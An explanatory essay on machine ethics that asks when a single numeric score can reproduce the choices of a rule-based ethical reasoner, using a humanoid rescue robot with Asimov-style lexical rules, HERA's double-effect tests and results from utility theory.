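# Combining ethical metrics into one score that matches a rule-based ethical reasoner

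## Why a machine with ethical rules might also need a single score

Machine ethics is the study of how to make robots and other autonomous systems behave ethically. A designer can write explicit ethical rules and have a program apply them to the machine's options. Alternatively, the designer can measure each option on several ethical criteria, combine the measurements into a single score, and have the machine choose the option with the highest score. Rules are easier to read and check, but many standard search and learning methods need a numerical score. A designer who trusts the rules and also wants to use those methods has to find a score that leads to the same decisions, and it is not obvious that one always exists.

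Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) faced this problem with a small humanoid robot in *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They had the robot decide using ranked rules and deliberately kept its measurements separate. Near the end of the paper, they noted that a better version would probably have to combine them.

### The robot and its rules

The robot's controller has the usual three layers, which set goals, break goals into tasks, and turn tasks into movements. Bremner and colleagues added an ethical layer between the tasks and the movements, so that the robot checks a task before acting on it. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) traces such checks back to Ronald Arkin's *ethical governor* for autonomous weapons, a program that vetoed any lethal action that broke a prohibition or left an obligation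 unmet. A veto can only stop an action, but Bremner and colleagues wanted a robot that also steps in when a person is walking into danger, so the ethical layer has to produce options of its own.

The layer has four modules. The Simulation Module simulates each option with a simple model of the robot, the human and the room, and measures the outcome. The Ethical Decision Module uses the rules to compare the outcomes and pick an option. If every option from the ordinary controller leaves the human too close to danger, the Planner Module adds three more. These are points on the human's predicted path where the robot could get in the way, starting with the earliest one it can reach in time. The last module is an "ethical black box", which records the measurements, the comparisons and the choice, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

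A program that chooses among options by explicit ethical rules is a *reasoner*, and in this robot the Ethical Decision Module is the reasoner. An *option* is any action or plan open to the machine in a given situation; here it is just a spot to walk to. For each option the simulation yields five numbers:

- the human's distance from danger
- the robot's distance from danger
- the robot's distance from its objective
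- how long the robot would wait at the meeting point before the human got there
- how far the robot would have to walk

A number like these, which measures how an option does on one criterion, is a *metric*.

The rules follow Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, with a tie-breaker at the end. The authors do not recommend Asimov's laws as a real code of ethics. They point out, for example, that the laws give no answer when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one. They used them because they are simple and well known. In order of importance, the rules are:

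1. Prefer the option that keeps the human farther from danger.
2. Prefer the option that brings the robot nearer its objective. This stands in for Asimov's law of obedience, and in the experiments it counted only when the human had ordered the robot to go there.
3. Prefer the option that keeps the robot itself farther from danger.
4. If the human is far from danger, prefer the longer wait at the meeting point, since a long wait leaves room for errors in the predicted paths. If the human is close to danger, prefer the shorter walk, since every step carries some risk of a fall.

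A lower rule applies only when two options tie on every rule above it. This arrangement is called *lexical priority*, or a lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries sort words by their first letter and use the next letter only to break ties.

Two options almost never leave the human at exactly the same distance from danger. Under strict lexical priority, the top rule would therefore determine nearly every choice by itself, sometimes because of a one-centimetre difference. To keep small changes in the sensor readings from affecting the robot's behaviour too much, Bremner and colleagues gave each of the top three metrics a *good-enough threshold*, a level beyond which further improvement no longer counts. In most of the experiments, the threshold was 1.5 metres for both distances from danger and 0.5 metres for the distance to the objective.

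Two options tie on a metric if both are good enough, and the next rule then applies. If only one is good enough, it wins. If neither is, the better one wins, however small the margin. So for the human's distance from danger, 1.6 metres and 2.4 metres count as equal, while 1.4 metres beats 1.3. The thresholds themselves have ethical consequences. The authors remark that a high threshold on the robot's distance from danger makes the robot more inclined to protect itself.

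(Anyone who checks this against the paper will find that the formal definition as printed, read literally, favours the option that leaves the human nearer the danger. The authors' prose and experiments go the other way, and so does the supplement by Bremner and colleagues.)

### Five demonstrations and a formal check

The test arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and held object A, which counted as dangerous, and object B, which counted as safe. A second robot played the human and moved at about 2 centimetres a second, half the ethical robot's speed, so the ethical robot had time to get in front of it. The ethical layer re-evaluated its choice about once a second. Bremner and colleagues report one demonstration trial for each of the five experiments. They describe these trials as representative of several with the same settings but give no success rates.

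In the first experiment, the "human" stood still and the robot's own objective was the dangerous object A. The robot went to B instead because it had no order to follow and nobody else was at risk. The only change in the next experiment was that the human had ordered the robot to go to A, and it did so despite the danger to itself.

The rescue experiment shows how more of the rules apply. The human was heading for object A, and the robot, which had no orders, could go to A, go to B or intercept the human at one of three points. Going to either object or intercepting at the last point would have let the human come closer to danger than the 1.5-metre threshold. The two earlier points kept the human far enough away, but both put the robot closer to danger than its own threshold, so it chose the one that kept it farther away. Once the human had stopped, the robot carried on to B. In a repeat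 of the rescue with an order to go to A, the robot intercepted the human first and obeyed afterwards.

The last experiment switched on the tie-breaker and cut both danger thresholds to 1 metre so that the tie-breaker could have an effect in such a small arena. The two earlier interception points now tied on every criterion ranked above waiting time, so the robot chose the one with the longer wait. It met the human much closer to the danger than before, but stood directly on the human's path instead of arriving from the side. Because the rules and the thresholds changed together, the trial cannot separate their effects. It does show how much the thresholds matter, since under the old ones the robot's own safety would have determined the choice before waiting time was considered.

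Five trials say little about situations that nobody tried, and for those the authors turned to *model checking*, in which a program works through every possible input to a piece of software and looks for a case where it breaks a stated property. They checked three properties, one for each of Asimov's laws:

- The module never picks an option when another is better for the human.
- It picks an option farther from the ordered objective only when that option is better for the human.
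- It picks an option more dangerous to the robot only when that option is better on the objective or for the human.

With two options, the check covered 1,192 states and took under a minute per property. With three options, it was abandoned after a week. Restricting the checker to consistent comparisons, where X beats Z whenever X beats Y and Y beats Z, reduced the model to about 1.7 million states. The checker then confirmed all three properties, taking 64 to 76 hours for each. The supplement gives an informal argument that the robot's real comparisons are consistent, assuming no two options have exactly the same value on a metric.

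This verifies only how the module chooses between options. If the simulation predicts the human's path wrongly, the human can come to harm even if the module follows its rules perfectly. The authors acknowledge this and claim only that the robot acts for the right reasons, not that it always does the right thing. The rescue also involved five options, more than the checker handled, although the authors argue that three are enough because the planner adds three at a time.

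### Why the authors refused a single number, and why they may need one

An earlier robot from the same line of work combined its metrics into a single number. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that this is computationally efficient and lets a designer tune the robot's behaviour by adjusting the function's parameters. They gave it up because people find it hard to see from a number why one option beat another, and because model checking needs a finite set of cases. A comparison by rule has three possible results (this option, that option, or a tie), while a numerical value can be almost anything. The checker in the 2019 study used only the results of comparisons, not distances in metres.

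Dennis and Fisher argue more broadly that ethical reasoning is "inherently multi-objective", because several considerations are in play and the machine must somehow choose among them. Even if the whole aim is human well-being, a designer cannot easily write that down as a function to maximise. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are exactly as bad as one death, which few people would accept. Making a death −1,000 only raises the number of injuries to a hundred (author's own arithmetic).

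Designers still use such numbers. The robot governor in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) calculates the ethical risk of a task by adding 0.6 times the predicted probability that the task is unsafe to 0.2 times each of two measures of the prediction's uncertainty. Its designers set the weights empirically.

For Bremner and colleagues, the need for a single score comes from the planner, which picks its three interception points by a procedure designed for this one arena. In their section on further work, they acknowledge that the resulting plans are unlikely to be the best possible even there, and that such a procedure could be hard to devise for other settings. They suggest a more general method, Bayesian optimisation, which simulates a few plans and fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the results. The model predicts how good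 untried plans would be and how uncertain each prediction is, and the method uses these predictions to choose the next plan to simulate. In its usual form the method needs one number per plan, because that number is what the model predicts. Bremner and colleagues note that somebody would have to define an overall score "reflective of how the Ethical Decision Module does its reasoning", but they do not propose one.

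The same need arises in *reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed attempts to make such agents behave ethically and found that most modify either the reward or the policy, which is the agent's way of choosing actions. A designer who modifies the reward has to express the ethics as a number.

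Some designs keep the rules separate from the optimiser. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) mentions one called GRACE, which handles obligations in a different component from the one that pursues goals. In *Principles2Plan*, Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025) have a person and a language model draw up ethical rules together, which the person then ranks and passes to an automated planner. Where such a design works, it doesn't need a score that imitates the rules. A search like the one Bremner and colleagues propose still does, because it uses only the score to choose where to look next.

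There is some reason to think that a single score can match the rules, at least in simple cases. The first robot in this line of work, a small wheeled one, chose actions by a score that combined its progress towards the goal, the danger to itself, the danger to humans and its distance from them. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) replaced this score with a strict order of precedence. Their program keeps the options that are best for the humans, then chooses from those the ones that are best for the robot. It can therefore veto an option that is bad for a human, however good it is otherwise. They mention in passing that suitable weights in the original score produce the same vetoes, and that the original robot had such weights. But a score that produces the same vetoes may still disagree with the rules on other choices, and the 2015 rules had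 no thresholds for what counts as good enough.

### The problem, stated generally

A *score* is one number computed from an option's metrics, which the machine tries to make as high as possible. The technical literature calls it a scalar objective, and calls the step from several objectives to one *scalarisation*. The commonest kind is the *weighted sum*. If an option x has metrics m₁(x) to mₙ(x), its weighted sum is

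score(x) = w₁m₁(x) + w₂m₂(x) + … + wₙmₙ(x)

where the weights w₁ to wₙ are fixed numbers. A metric that ought to be low, such as walking distance, gets a negative weight.

The problem is to find a score that agrees with a given reasoner and can be computed without running it, from the option's own metrics and perhaps some facts about the situation. Without the second condition the problem would be trivial, since one could run the reasoner on all the options and number them in the order it ranks them. The condition is needed because a search method has to score each plan as it comes, before it has the others to compare it with. For the 2019 robot, the score must use at least one fact about the situation, because the robot's tie-breaker depends on whether the human is close to danger.

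The table below gives three invented options for a robot with the 2019 rules and the 1.5-metre and 0.5-metre thresholds. The human is walking towards a dangerous object and has ordered the robot to go to a safe one. All distances are in metres. The last column is a weighted sum with equal weights, which adds the two distances from danger and subtracts the distance to the objective and the length of the walk (author's own arithmetic).

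| Option | Human from danger | Robot to objective | Robot from danger | Walk | Order under the rules | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept late | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Intercept early | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Go straight to objective | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3 | 0.1 |

The rules rank going straight to the objective last because it lets the human get within half a metre of the danger. Both interceptions keep the human safe enough, so the rules prefer the late one, which ends nearer to the objective. The robot's own safety and the length of the walk don't affect this ranking. The equal-weight sum ranks the early interception first and the late one last, below the option that abandons the human. It counts the human's extra 0.8 metres of distance, which the rules ignore, and it lets the robot's own safety and a short walk offset a worse result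 on the objective.

"Agrees with the reasoner" can mean three things:

- **Match on choice.** In every situation, the option with the highest score is the one the reasoner chooses. Scores of 3, 1 and 2 for the options in the table, from top to bottom, match on choice. They still put going straight to the objective above the early interception, which the rules do not.
- **Match on ranking.** The score orders every pair of options as the reasoner does, and gives equal scores where the reasoner sees a tie. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 would do it.
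- **Match under risk.** When the result of an action is uncertain, the expected score, meaning the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, orders the uncertain prospects as the reasoner does.

A score that ranks actions in the same order as the rule-based reasoner will also pick the same action, but it is not guaranteed to do so under risk. Suppose one action has an even chance of ending like the late interception or like going straight to the objective, and the alternative is a certain early interception, which ranks between those two outcomes. Scores of 10, 9 and 0 rank the three outcomes correctly, and so do scores of 10, 1 and 0. The gamble has an expected score of 5 on both sets (author's own arithmetic), so the early interception is the better choice when it scores 9 and the gamble is better when it scores 1.

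The kind of match a designer needs depends on how the score will be used. If a search only has to return its best plan, a match on choice is enough. A learning agent whose actions have uncertain results maximises expected reward, so it needs a match under risk. The 2019 robot provides no standard for this, because it simulates a single future for each option and its rules do not cover gambles. Someone would have to extend the rules to gambles before an expected score could match them.

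## Rules that no score can reproduce

For some rule-based reasoners, no score can match the rules. Economists have long studied when such a score exists for a person's preferences. They call it a *utility function*, which gives each option a number so that the person always prefers the option with the higher number. Their results also apply to machines if the reasoner's verdicts replace the person's preferences.

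### Numbering a consistent ranking

Fishburn (1970) proves in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* that some score matches the reasoner's ranking if the ranking is complete and transitive and the options are countable. A ranking is *complete* if, for any two options, it either ranks one above the other or ranks them as tied. It is *transitive* if A is at least as good as C whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C. Options are *countable* if they can be written in a list with a first, a second, a third and so on, even if the list never ends.

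The proof assigns each option a number, working down the list. The first option gets 0, and any option that ties with an earlier one gets the same number. If the option in place m ranks above every earlier option, it gets m, and if it ranks below them all, it gets −m. An option that falls between two earlier ones gets a fraction between their numbers. Such a fraction always exists, so earlier numbers never have to change.

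The three options in the earlier table, from top to bottom, would get scores of 0, −2 and −3. If the planner then found a fourth plan that the rules ranked between the two interceptions, that plan could get −1 (author's own arithmetic).

The converse also holds, for any number of options. The ordering of numbers is complete and transitive, so no score can match a reasoner's ranking if that ranking is incomplete or not transitive.

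The recipe is of little practical use, though, because somebody has to run the reasoner to give the fourth plan its −1, and a useful score has to work without the reasoner. A designer could run all the comparisons in advance and store the numbers in a table, but only for a few metrics. If each metric takes 300 values, three metrics give 27 million combinations, which a computer can sort, but five give about 2.4 trillion (author's own arithmetic).

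Running the reasoner on two plans need not be slow. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that ranks plans by values in order of priority, and proves that a computer can compare two given plans efficiently. Finding out whether any plan beats a given one is much harder, because the problem is PSPACE-complete and nobody knows a fast general method for problems in that class. The search is therefore the slow part, and a score used in the search needs a formula that gives the right number for plans nobody has compared yet.

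### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

A formula can only tell two options apart if their metrics differ. Some ethical rules depend on things that the obvious metrics leave out.

One example is the *doctrine of double effect*, which allows an agent to cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end but not as a means to it. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, turn it into a test that a program can run. HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that judges actions by several ethical principles. The user describes a situation by listing the possible actions, their consequences, what causes what, what the agent intends, and a number for how good or bad each consequence is. Under the principle of double effect, an action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

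1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The consequences of the act add up to more good than bad.

The program checks the fourth condition with a "but-for" test, in which one event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The bad consequence is a means to the good one if the good one would not have happened without it.

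Lindner and colleagues apply the test to three cases. In the first, a bystander can throw a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the second, a care robot falsely tells an old man that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes it, exercises and stays healthy. In the third, an overloaded boat is about to sink with everyone aboard, and the crew can throw the heaviest passenger into the sea to save the other three.

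| Act | Harm | Benefit | Is the harm a means? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | −1 (one death) | +5 (five people live) | No | Permitted |
| Tell the lie | −1 (a false belief) | +5 (good health) | Yes | Forbidden |
| Throw the man overboard | −1 (one death) | +3 (three people live) | No | Permitted |

The switch and the lie have the same harm and benefit. The one person's death does nothing to save the five, who would be just as safe if the side track were empty. But the old man exercises because of his false belief.

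No function of harm and benefit can match a reasoner that acts when double effect permits the act and otherwise does nothing. In these models, doing nothing causes nothing, so its harm and benefit are both 0. To match the reasoner, the score of (−1, +5) would have to be higher than the score of (0, 0) in the trolley case and lower in the case of the lie (author's own arithmetic).

The obvious fix is to add a metric that equals 1 if a harm serves as a means and 0 if it doesn't. The machine would need a causal model to compute it. The 2019 robot's simulation would not be enough, because it produces only distances and a waiting time, which don't show why the human ended up safe.

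The new metric must also use the reasoner's definition of a means. In the boat case, the program by Lindner and colleagues permits throwing a man overboard because he would have drowned anyway, so the act is not a but-for cause of his death. They admit that the case seems to break the fourth condition, and it looks like a plain example of using a man's death to save others. A designer who computed the metric from common sense would probably fail to match the reasoner on this case.

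Adding a metric for every condition does, to some extent, rebuild the reasoner inside the score. But each verdict under double effect depends only on the option itself and its causes and effects, so a search could still compute the extra metrics one plan at a time. Adding metrics works wherever the missing facts are about the single option.

### Cycles

Better metrics do not help if the rules are inconsistent when taken together, which can happen even when each comparison looks sensible on its own.

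A designer might have the robot ignore small differences rather than use good-enough thresholds. The first metric would decide between two options only if they differed on it by more than some margin. Otherwise, the second metric would decide. Decision theorists call this rule a *lexicographic semiorder*.

Suppose the margin is 1, higher is better on both metrics, and the machine can choose (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1).

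- (2, 0) beats (0, 2), because they differ by 2 on the first metric.
- (0, 2) beats (1, 1), because they differ by only 1 on the first metric and (0, 2) is better on the second.
- (1, 1) beats (2, 0), again because the first metric differs by only 1 and the second decides.

A score would have to rank (2, 0) above (0, 2), (0, 2) above (1, 1), and (1, 1) above (2, 0), so the score of (2, 0) would have to be higher than itself (author's own arithmetic).

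Ties on the first metric cause this. With a margin of 1, the value 0 ties with 1 and 1 ties with 2, yet 2 beats 0. Fishburn gives the example of a person who thinks about $1,000 is the right amount of funding and likes an amount less the further it is from $1,000. This person prefers $955 to $950 but has no clear preference between either of them and $1,080.

A margin on a single metric causes little trouble by itself. It produces what economists call a semiorder. Fishburn reports that finitely many options ordered this way can still be given numbers so that one option beats another exactly when its number is higher by more than a fixed amount. A machine that picks the option with the highest number will then never pick a beaten option. The cycle appears when a second metric breaks the ties, because it can favor the option that is slightly worse on the first metric.

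A program facing the three options still has to act. If it compares them one after another and keeps the winner each time, whichever option enters last wins (author's own arithmetic). There seems to be little reason to want a score to copy this behavior, so a designer who discovers a cycle should repair the rules before trying to match them.

A good-enough threshold does not cause a cycle. It is equivalent to replacing every value beyond the threshold with the threshold itself. The robot then compares ordinary numbers, one metric at a time, and equality between numbers is transitive.

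Rounding also avoids cycles. If the robot rounds distances to the nearest 10 centimetres, options that round to the same figure tie, and these ties are transitive. However, rounding creates edges where a tiny change matters. Distances of 1.44 and 1.46 metres round to different figures although they are only 2 centimetres apart. The margin was meant to remove such edges, but transitive ties on a continuous scale always leave some, unless all values tie.

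### Verdicts that depend on the other options

So far, each comparison between two options has had a fixed result. But some moral judgements about an option change when another option becomes available. The economist Amartya Sen called this *menu dependence*.

The philosopher Joe Horton's *all-or-nothing problem* is a good example. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer, 2019) restates it with a case in which two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, lose both arms saving one child, or lose both arms saving both children. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great, but saving only one child seems wrong because you could save the other with no further sacrifice.

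If you couldn't save both children, sacrificing your arms to save one would be heroic. That option is the same even when you could save both, because one child is still saved and you still lose both arms.

Suppose a designer wants the permissible options to be exactly those with the highest score. If the only options are saving one of two children and doing nothing, both are permissible, so they must score the same. If saving both children is also an option, doing nothing is still permissible but saving only one is not, so doing nothing must score higher than saving one. A score based only on each option's own metrics cannot meet both requirements, because it stays the same when another option is added (author's own arithmetic).

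The difficulty here depends on doing nothing staying permissible. A score can reproduce many other rules that make an option's status depend on its alternatives. For example, HERA's utilitarian principle permits an act only if no available alternative has a higher total utility, so it would also forbid saving one child when one could save both for the same sacrifice. A score easily reproduces that verdict because saving both scores higher.

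Matching only the final choice often avoids the difficulty, but not always. Counting the children saved gives a score that matches a machine that always saves as many as it can, but there may be no score that matches a machine that first rules out wrong options and then follows its owner's wishes. Horton imagines a person who dislikes one of the children and is willing to save the other but not both. Suppose this person owns a robot with an ethical governor, and would rather have it save the favoured child than do nothing, and do nothing than save both. If the robot can only save that child or do nothing, it saves the child. If it can also save both, the governor rules out saving only one, and the robot does nothing. To match both choices, a score would have to rank saving one child above doing nothing in the first situation and below it in the second (author's own example).

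The robot's behaviour is also bad in itself, since a child dies because the robot gained the ability to save two. Horton raises the same problem for people. If doing nothing is permissible and saving one child is wrong, it seems to follow that you ought to save neither rather than only one, which he finds implausible. He answers that because you are willing to give up your arms for one child, you ought to save both, and if you won't, you ought to do the next best thing and save one.

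Pummer sees two difficulties with this answer. It implies that nobody does more than duty requires by making a sacrifice for others, since anyone who makes the sacrifice was willing to, and so was required to. It also requires less of people who are entirely unwilling to help than of people who are willing but end up not helping.

Pummer prefers to reject the inference that if one option is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the permissible one. In his example, one button saves a hundred children, and another saves the same hundred and also saves a different child from losing a foot. Pressing either button drops you into burning coals, where you die in agony. Doing nothing is permissible, and saving the hundred without saving the foot is wrong. It would be absurd to conclude that, if you are not going to save the foot, you ought to let the hundred children die. In his view,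 you have a *conditional permission* to save only the hundred, which holds given that you are not going to do the best thing.

This matters for scores because it separates how good an option is from whether it is permissible. Pummer holds that saving only the hundred is morally better than doing nothing, even though it is wrong and doing nothing is not. A designer who agrees can score the three options from best to worst, but no cutoff will separate the permissible options from the wrong one, because the wrong one lies between them.

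How often a machine would face this problem depends on what it may refuse to do. In Horton's case, the agent may do nothing because helping would harm the agent. A designer may well decide that damage to a robot never excuses letting a child die, and the problem doesn't arise in this case for a robot that must always do the best it can. It does arise when the harm would fall on a person whose sacrifice the machine has no right to demand.

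An extra metric could record how many more people the machine could have saved without making anything else worse. A score that includes this metric can match the rules, but computing the metric requires knowing the other options. That information is not yet available in a search that scores plans one by one. The 2019 robot avoids this problem because its rules compare two options without reference to any third.

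### Options that the rules leave unranked

A reasoner may also leave two options unranked. Grandi and colleagues give their robot values such as "never do anything dangerous", which a plan either satisfies or doesn't, and the designer sorts these values into levels of priority. In one version of their ranking, a plan beats another at a given level only if it satisfies all the values that the other satisfies and at least one more. If two plans are equal on all higher levels, but each satisfies a value at this level that the other violates, they are left unranked.

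Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move and wait, which delays the delivery, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near an operating theatre, dangerous. The authors rank avoiding danger first, then avoiding annoyance, then the robot's goals, so the robot asks and waits. For an urgent delivery, they rank the robot's goals above avoiding annoyance, so the robot sounds its horn unless it is near an operating theatre.

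If the designer instead put everything on one level, the rules would not rank the two plans. Away from the theatre, asking avoids annoyance and using the horn avoids delay, so neither plan satisfies everything the other does. Grandi and colleagues also define a second ranking that counts how many values each plan satisfies. It can compare every pair of plans and would rank these two equally, with three values each (author's own arithmetic).

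Giving two unranked options the same score leads to a contradiction when one of them improves a little. Suppose values P, Q and R are on the same level. Plan A satisfies P, plan B satisfies Q, and plan A+ satisfies P and R. The stricter ranking puts A+ above A but leaves B unranked against both. If unranked options had equal scores, A and A+ would both score the same as B, so A+ could not score higher than A. Counting the satisfied values avoids the contradiction, but it puts A+ above B, which the stricter ranking does not do (author's own example).

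Fishburn proves that a weaker match is possible if there are countably many options, the reasoner's strict verdicts are transitive, and no option beats itself. Some score then gives the better option the higher number wherever the reasoner has a verdict. The proof uses Szpilrajn's 1930 theorem that one can always fill the gaps in such a ranking to make it complete. There are usually many ways to fill them, and the reasoner's rules give no basis for choosing among them.

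Such a score may be good enough for a search if the designer will accept any unbeaten option, because the reasoner never ranks another option above the one that scores highest. But the score hides the fact that the rules didn't settle which option is better. Fishburn lists several reasons why a person may have no preference between two things: they may be equally good, the person may be unsure, or the two may not be comparable. A single number doesn't distinguish between these cases. This would be a real loss for Lindner and colleagues, who want a robot to hesitate and ask people what they think when its ethical principles disagree.

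Besides double effect and utilitarianism, HERA has a *Pareto principle*, which forbids an option only if some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. In the trolley case, this principle permits both throwing the switch and refraining, because each leads to the death of someone who would survive under the other. A utilitarian score, by contrast, favors throwing the switch, because the utilities add up to 4 for throwing it and −4 for refraining.

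In a true dilemma, every option is forbidden, but at least one option still has the highest score because any finite set of numbers has a maximum. Lindner and colleagues include a deliberately silly case in which a robot must learn whether baking a cake and killing three people are good or bad. If both are bad, the principle of double effect forbids both. With utilities of −1 for the cake and −3 for the deaths, a robot that picks the option with the highest score bakes the cake.

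Baking the cake is the sensible thing to do, and a designer may prefer a machine that always chooses the least bad option. If the machine should stop instead, the designer can add "stop and ask a person" as an option with a fixed score and give every forbidden option a lower score. This handles dilemmas, but not cases where the rules cannot compare two acceptable options, since both would score higher than asking.

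### Lexical priority over continuous metrics

No score can reproduce some rankings, even if they are complete, transitive and depend only on the metrics. The best-known example is lexical priority, the ordering that the 2019 robot uses. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no score can reproduce lexical priority over two metrics if each can take any value on a continuous scale.

Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* gives a short version of the proof. Write an option as a pair (a, b), where higher is better on both metrics and the first has priority. Suppose a matching score exists.

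1. For every value a of the first metric, the option (a, 2) beats (a, 1), so it has a higher score. Between these two scores lies an interval on the number line, and each value of a has its own.
2. If a′ is greater than a, then (a′, 1) beats (a, 2), because the first metric decides. The whole interval for a′ therefore lies above the interval for a, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains at least one *rational number*, meaning a fraction of whole numbers. Pick one from each. Since the intervals don't overlap, different values of a get different fractions.
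4. There is now a separate fraction for every value on a continuous scale. But the fractions are countable and the values on a continuous scale are not, so there are not enough fractions. The score cannot exist.

The proof applies to a score of any form, so it rules out weighted sums and every other function, including functions with jumps and functions that nobody could write down.

The second metric does not have to be continuous, because the proof uses only two of its values. In Fishburn's example, the options are the numbers from −1 to 1. The number farther from zero ranks higher, and if two are equally far, such as −0.3 and 0.3, the positive one ranks higher. Each distance from zero then needs its own interval, as before. A robot that compared options first by an exact distance and then by a yes-or-no question would have the same problem.

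No score can reproduce lexical priority, because no gain on the second metric makes up for even a small loss on the first. Fishburn proves that a score exists if the ranking is complete and transitive, more of each metric is always better, and no option is infinitely better than another. The last condition means that if y ranks between x and z, some blend of x and z ranks below y and another ranks above it. Lexical priority breaks this condition when, for example, x = (0, 0), y = (0, 1) and z = (1, 0), because every blend of x and z has a first metric above 0 and so ranks above y (this report's arithmetic).

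Good-enough thresholds do not solve the problem for the 2019 robot, because the distances below 1.5 metres still form a continuous scale. If the robot has an order to go somewhere, two options at the same unsafe distance can differ in how close they bring it to the objective, so each unsafe distance needs its own interval of scores. Two intervals would be enough if the rule only classified the human as safe or unsafe.

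The result changes for real sensors and computers because they have finite precision. If the robot measures the human's distance to the nearest centimetre, there are 150 values below the threshold, from 0 to 149 centimetres, and one more for everything that is good enough. This gives 151 intervals, or 1,501 at millimetre precision (author's own arithmetic). If the other metrics also have finitely many values, Fishburn's recipe applies and a matching score exists. Simply giving the higher metric a large enough weight can produce such a score.

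A score computed from rounded measurements matches rules applied to those rounded measurements, which can give different verdicts from the same rules applied to exact ones. Human distances of 99.6 and 100.4 centimetres both round to 100. A reasoner that uses the rounded figures treats them as tied and moves on to the next rule, while one that uses the exact figures picks 100.4. The designer has to make the score and the reasoner round the same way.

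Rounding also makes the score jump. A movement of one millimetre can push the human's distance across a rounding boundary and change the score by more than the whole range of the lower metrics. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, point out that exact scores for lexical priority, where they exist, are generally discontinuous. Standard gradient-based methods, which follow the slope of a function towards better options, therefore do not apply. The search that Bremner and colleagues suggest would have a similar difficulty, since a Gaussian process normally assumes that similar plans have similar scores. Penlington and colleagues keep a smooth weighted sum and shrink the weights of the lower rules as the search goes on. The sum eventually agrees with the rules on any two given options, but there is generally no point in the search at which it agrees on all pairs.

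## What a weighted sum assumes, and how large its weights must be

A weighted sum may fail to reproduce the reasoner's ranking even when some other score does. It can match far fewer rankings than scores in general because it assumes that one unit of a metric always trades for the same amount of another, that no metric changes how much another matters, and that the units are meaningful. Ethical rules often violate these assumptions. Lexical priority violates only the first, and large enough weights can still reproduce its ranking as long as the metrics change in discrete steps.

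### Fixed rates and meaningful units

Suppose a robot's score is twice the human's distance from danger minus the length of its own walk, both in metres. The robot will walk up to two metres to move the human one metre farther from danger, whether the human starts ten centimetres or ten metres away from it. Most people would think the extra metre matters more in the first case. No choice of weights can express this, because the ratio of two weights sets a single rate of exchange between their metrics, whatever the metrics' values.

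An *additive score* is more flexible than a weighted sum because it puts each metric through its own curve before adding. If the curve for the human's distance flattens out, extra metres count for less once the human is safe. A weighted sum is an additive score in which every curve is a straight line.

Weights also depend on units. If the robot records the human's distance in centimetres, the weight of 2 has to become 0.02 to leave the decisions unchanged (author's own arithmetic), so a weight alone does not show how important its metric is. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) accordingly describe weights as "scaling constants" in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*. They want to compare military courses of action across many simulations without asking a commander for weights each time, so they put every ethical metric on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculate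 the weights from how the metrics vary in the simulations. They concede that these weights do not measure importance in the commander's sense. Their method therefore requires the commander to approve each metric beforehand, including whether its range reflects how much it matters, which moves the ethical judgement from the weights to the scales.

Some metrics have no real units. A designer might grade harm as none, minor, serious or fatal and number the grades from 0 to 3. In the sum, the step from serious to fatal then counts as much as the step from none to minor, although the grades only say which harm is worse. Moving the zero of a scale does not change the order of the options, because it adds the same amount to every option's score.

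### When one metric changes what another is worth

Decision theorists have a standard test for interaction between metrics, popularized by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. A group of metrics is *preferentially independent* of the others if the ranking of options that differ only within the group stays the same whatever values the other metrics have. If at least three metrics matter, every group passes this test, and the ranking has no sudden jumps, then some additive score, which sums one function per metric, matches the ranking. A weighted sum also requires each of those functions to be linear.

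The 2019 robot's tie-breaker fails the test. Two plans might tie on the three main rules, one with a ten-second wait and a two-metre walk, the other with a four-second wait and a one-metre walk. Under the rules, the better plan depends on whether the human is close to danger, but fixed weights on waiting and walking would rank the same plan higher either way (author's own example). A designer can fix this by using two sets of weights and switching between them.

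Lexical priority itself passes this test, because if two options have the same value on the first metric, the verdict between them does not depend on what that value is. Its trouble comes from the jumps.

The same issue arose in moral philosophy from a pair of cases by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought Smith's behaviour was no worse than Jones's, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan (1988) attacked this way of arguing in *The additive fallacy*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2002), he held that it assumes that if a factor matters at all, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. He thought this in turn rested on the assumption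 that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its factors. A weighted sum has this additive property, since a given change in one metric changes the score by the same amount in every situation.

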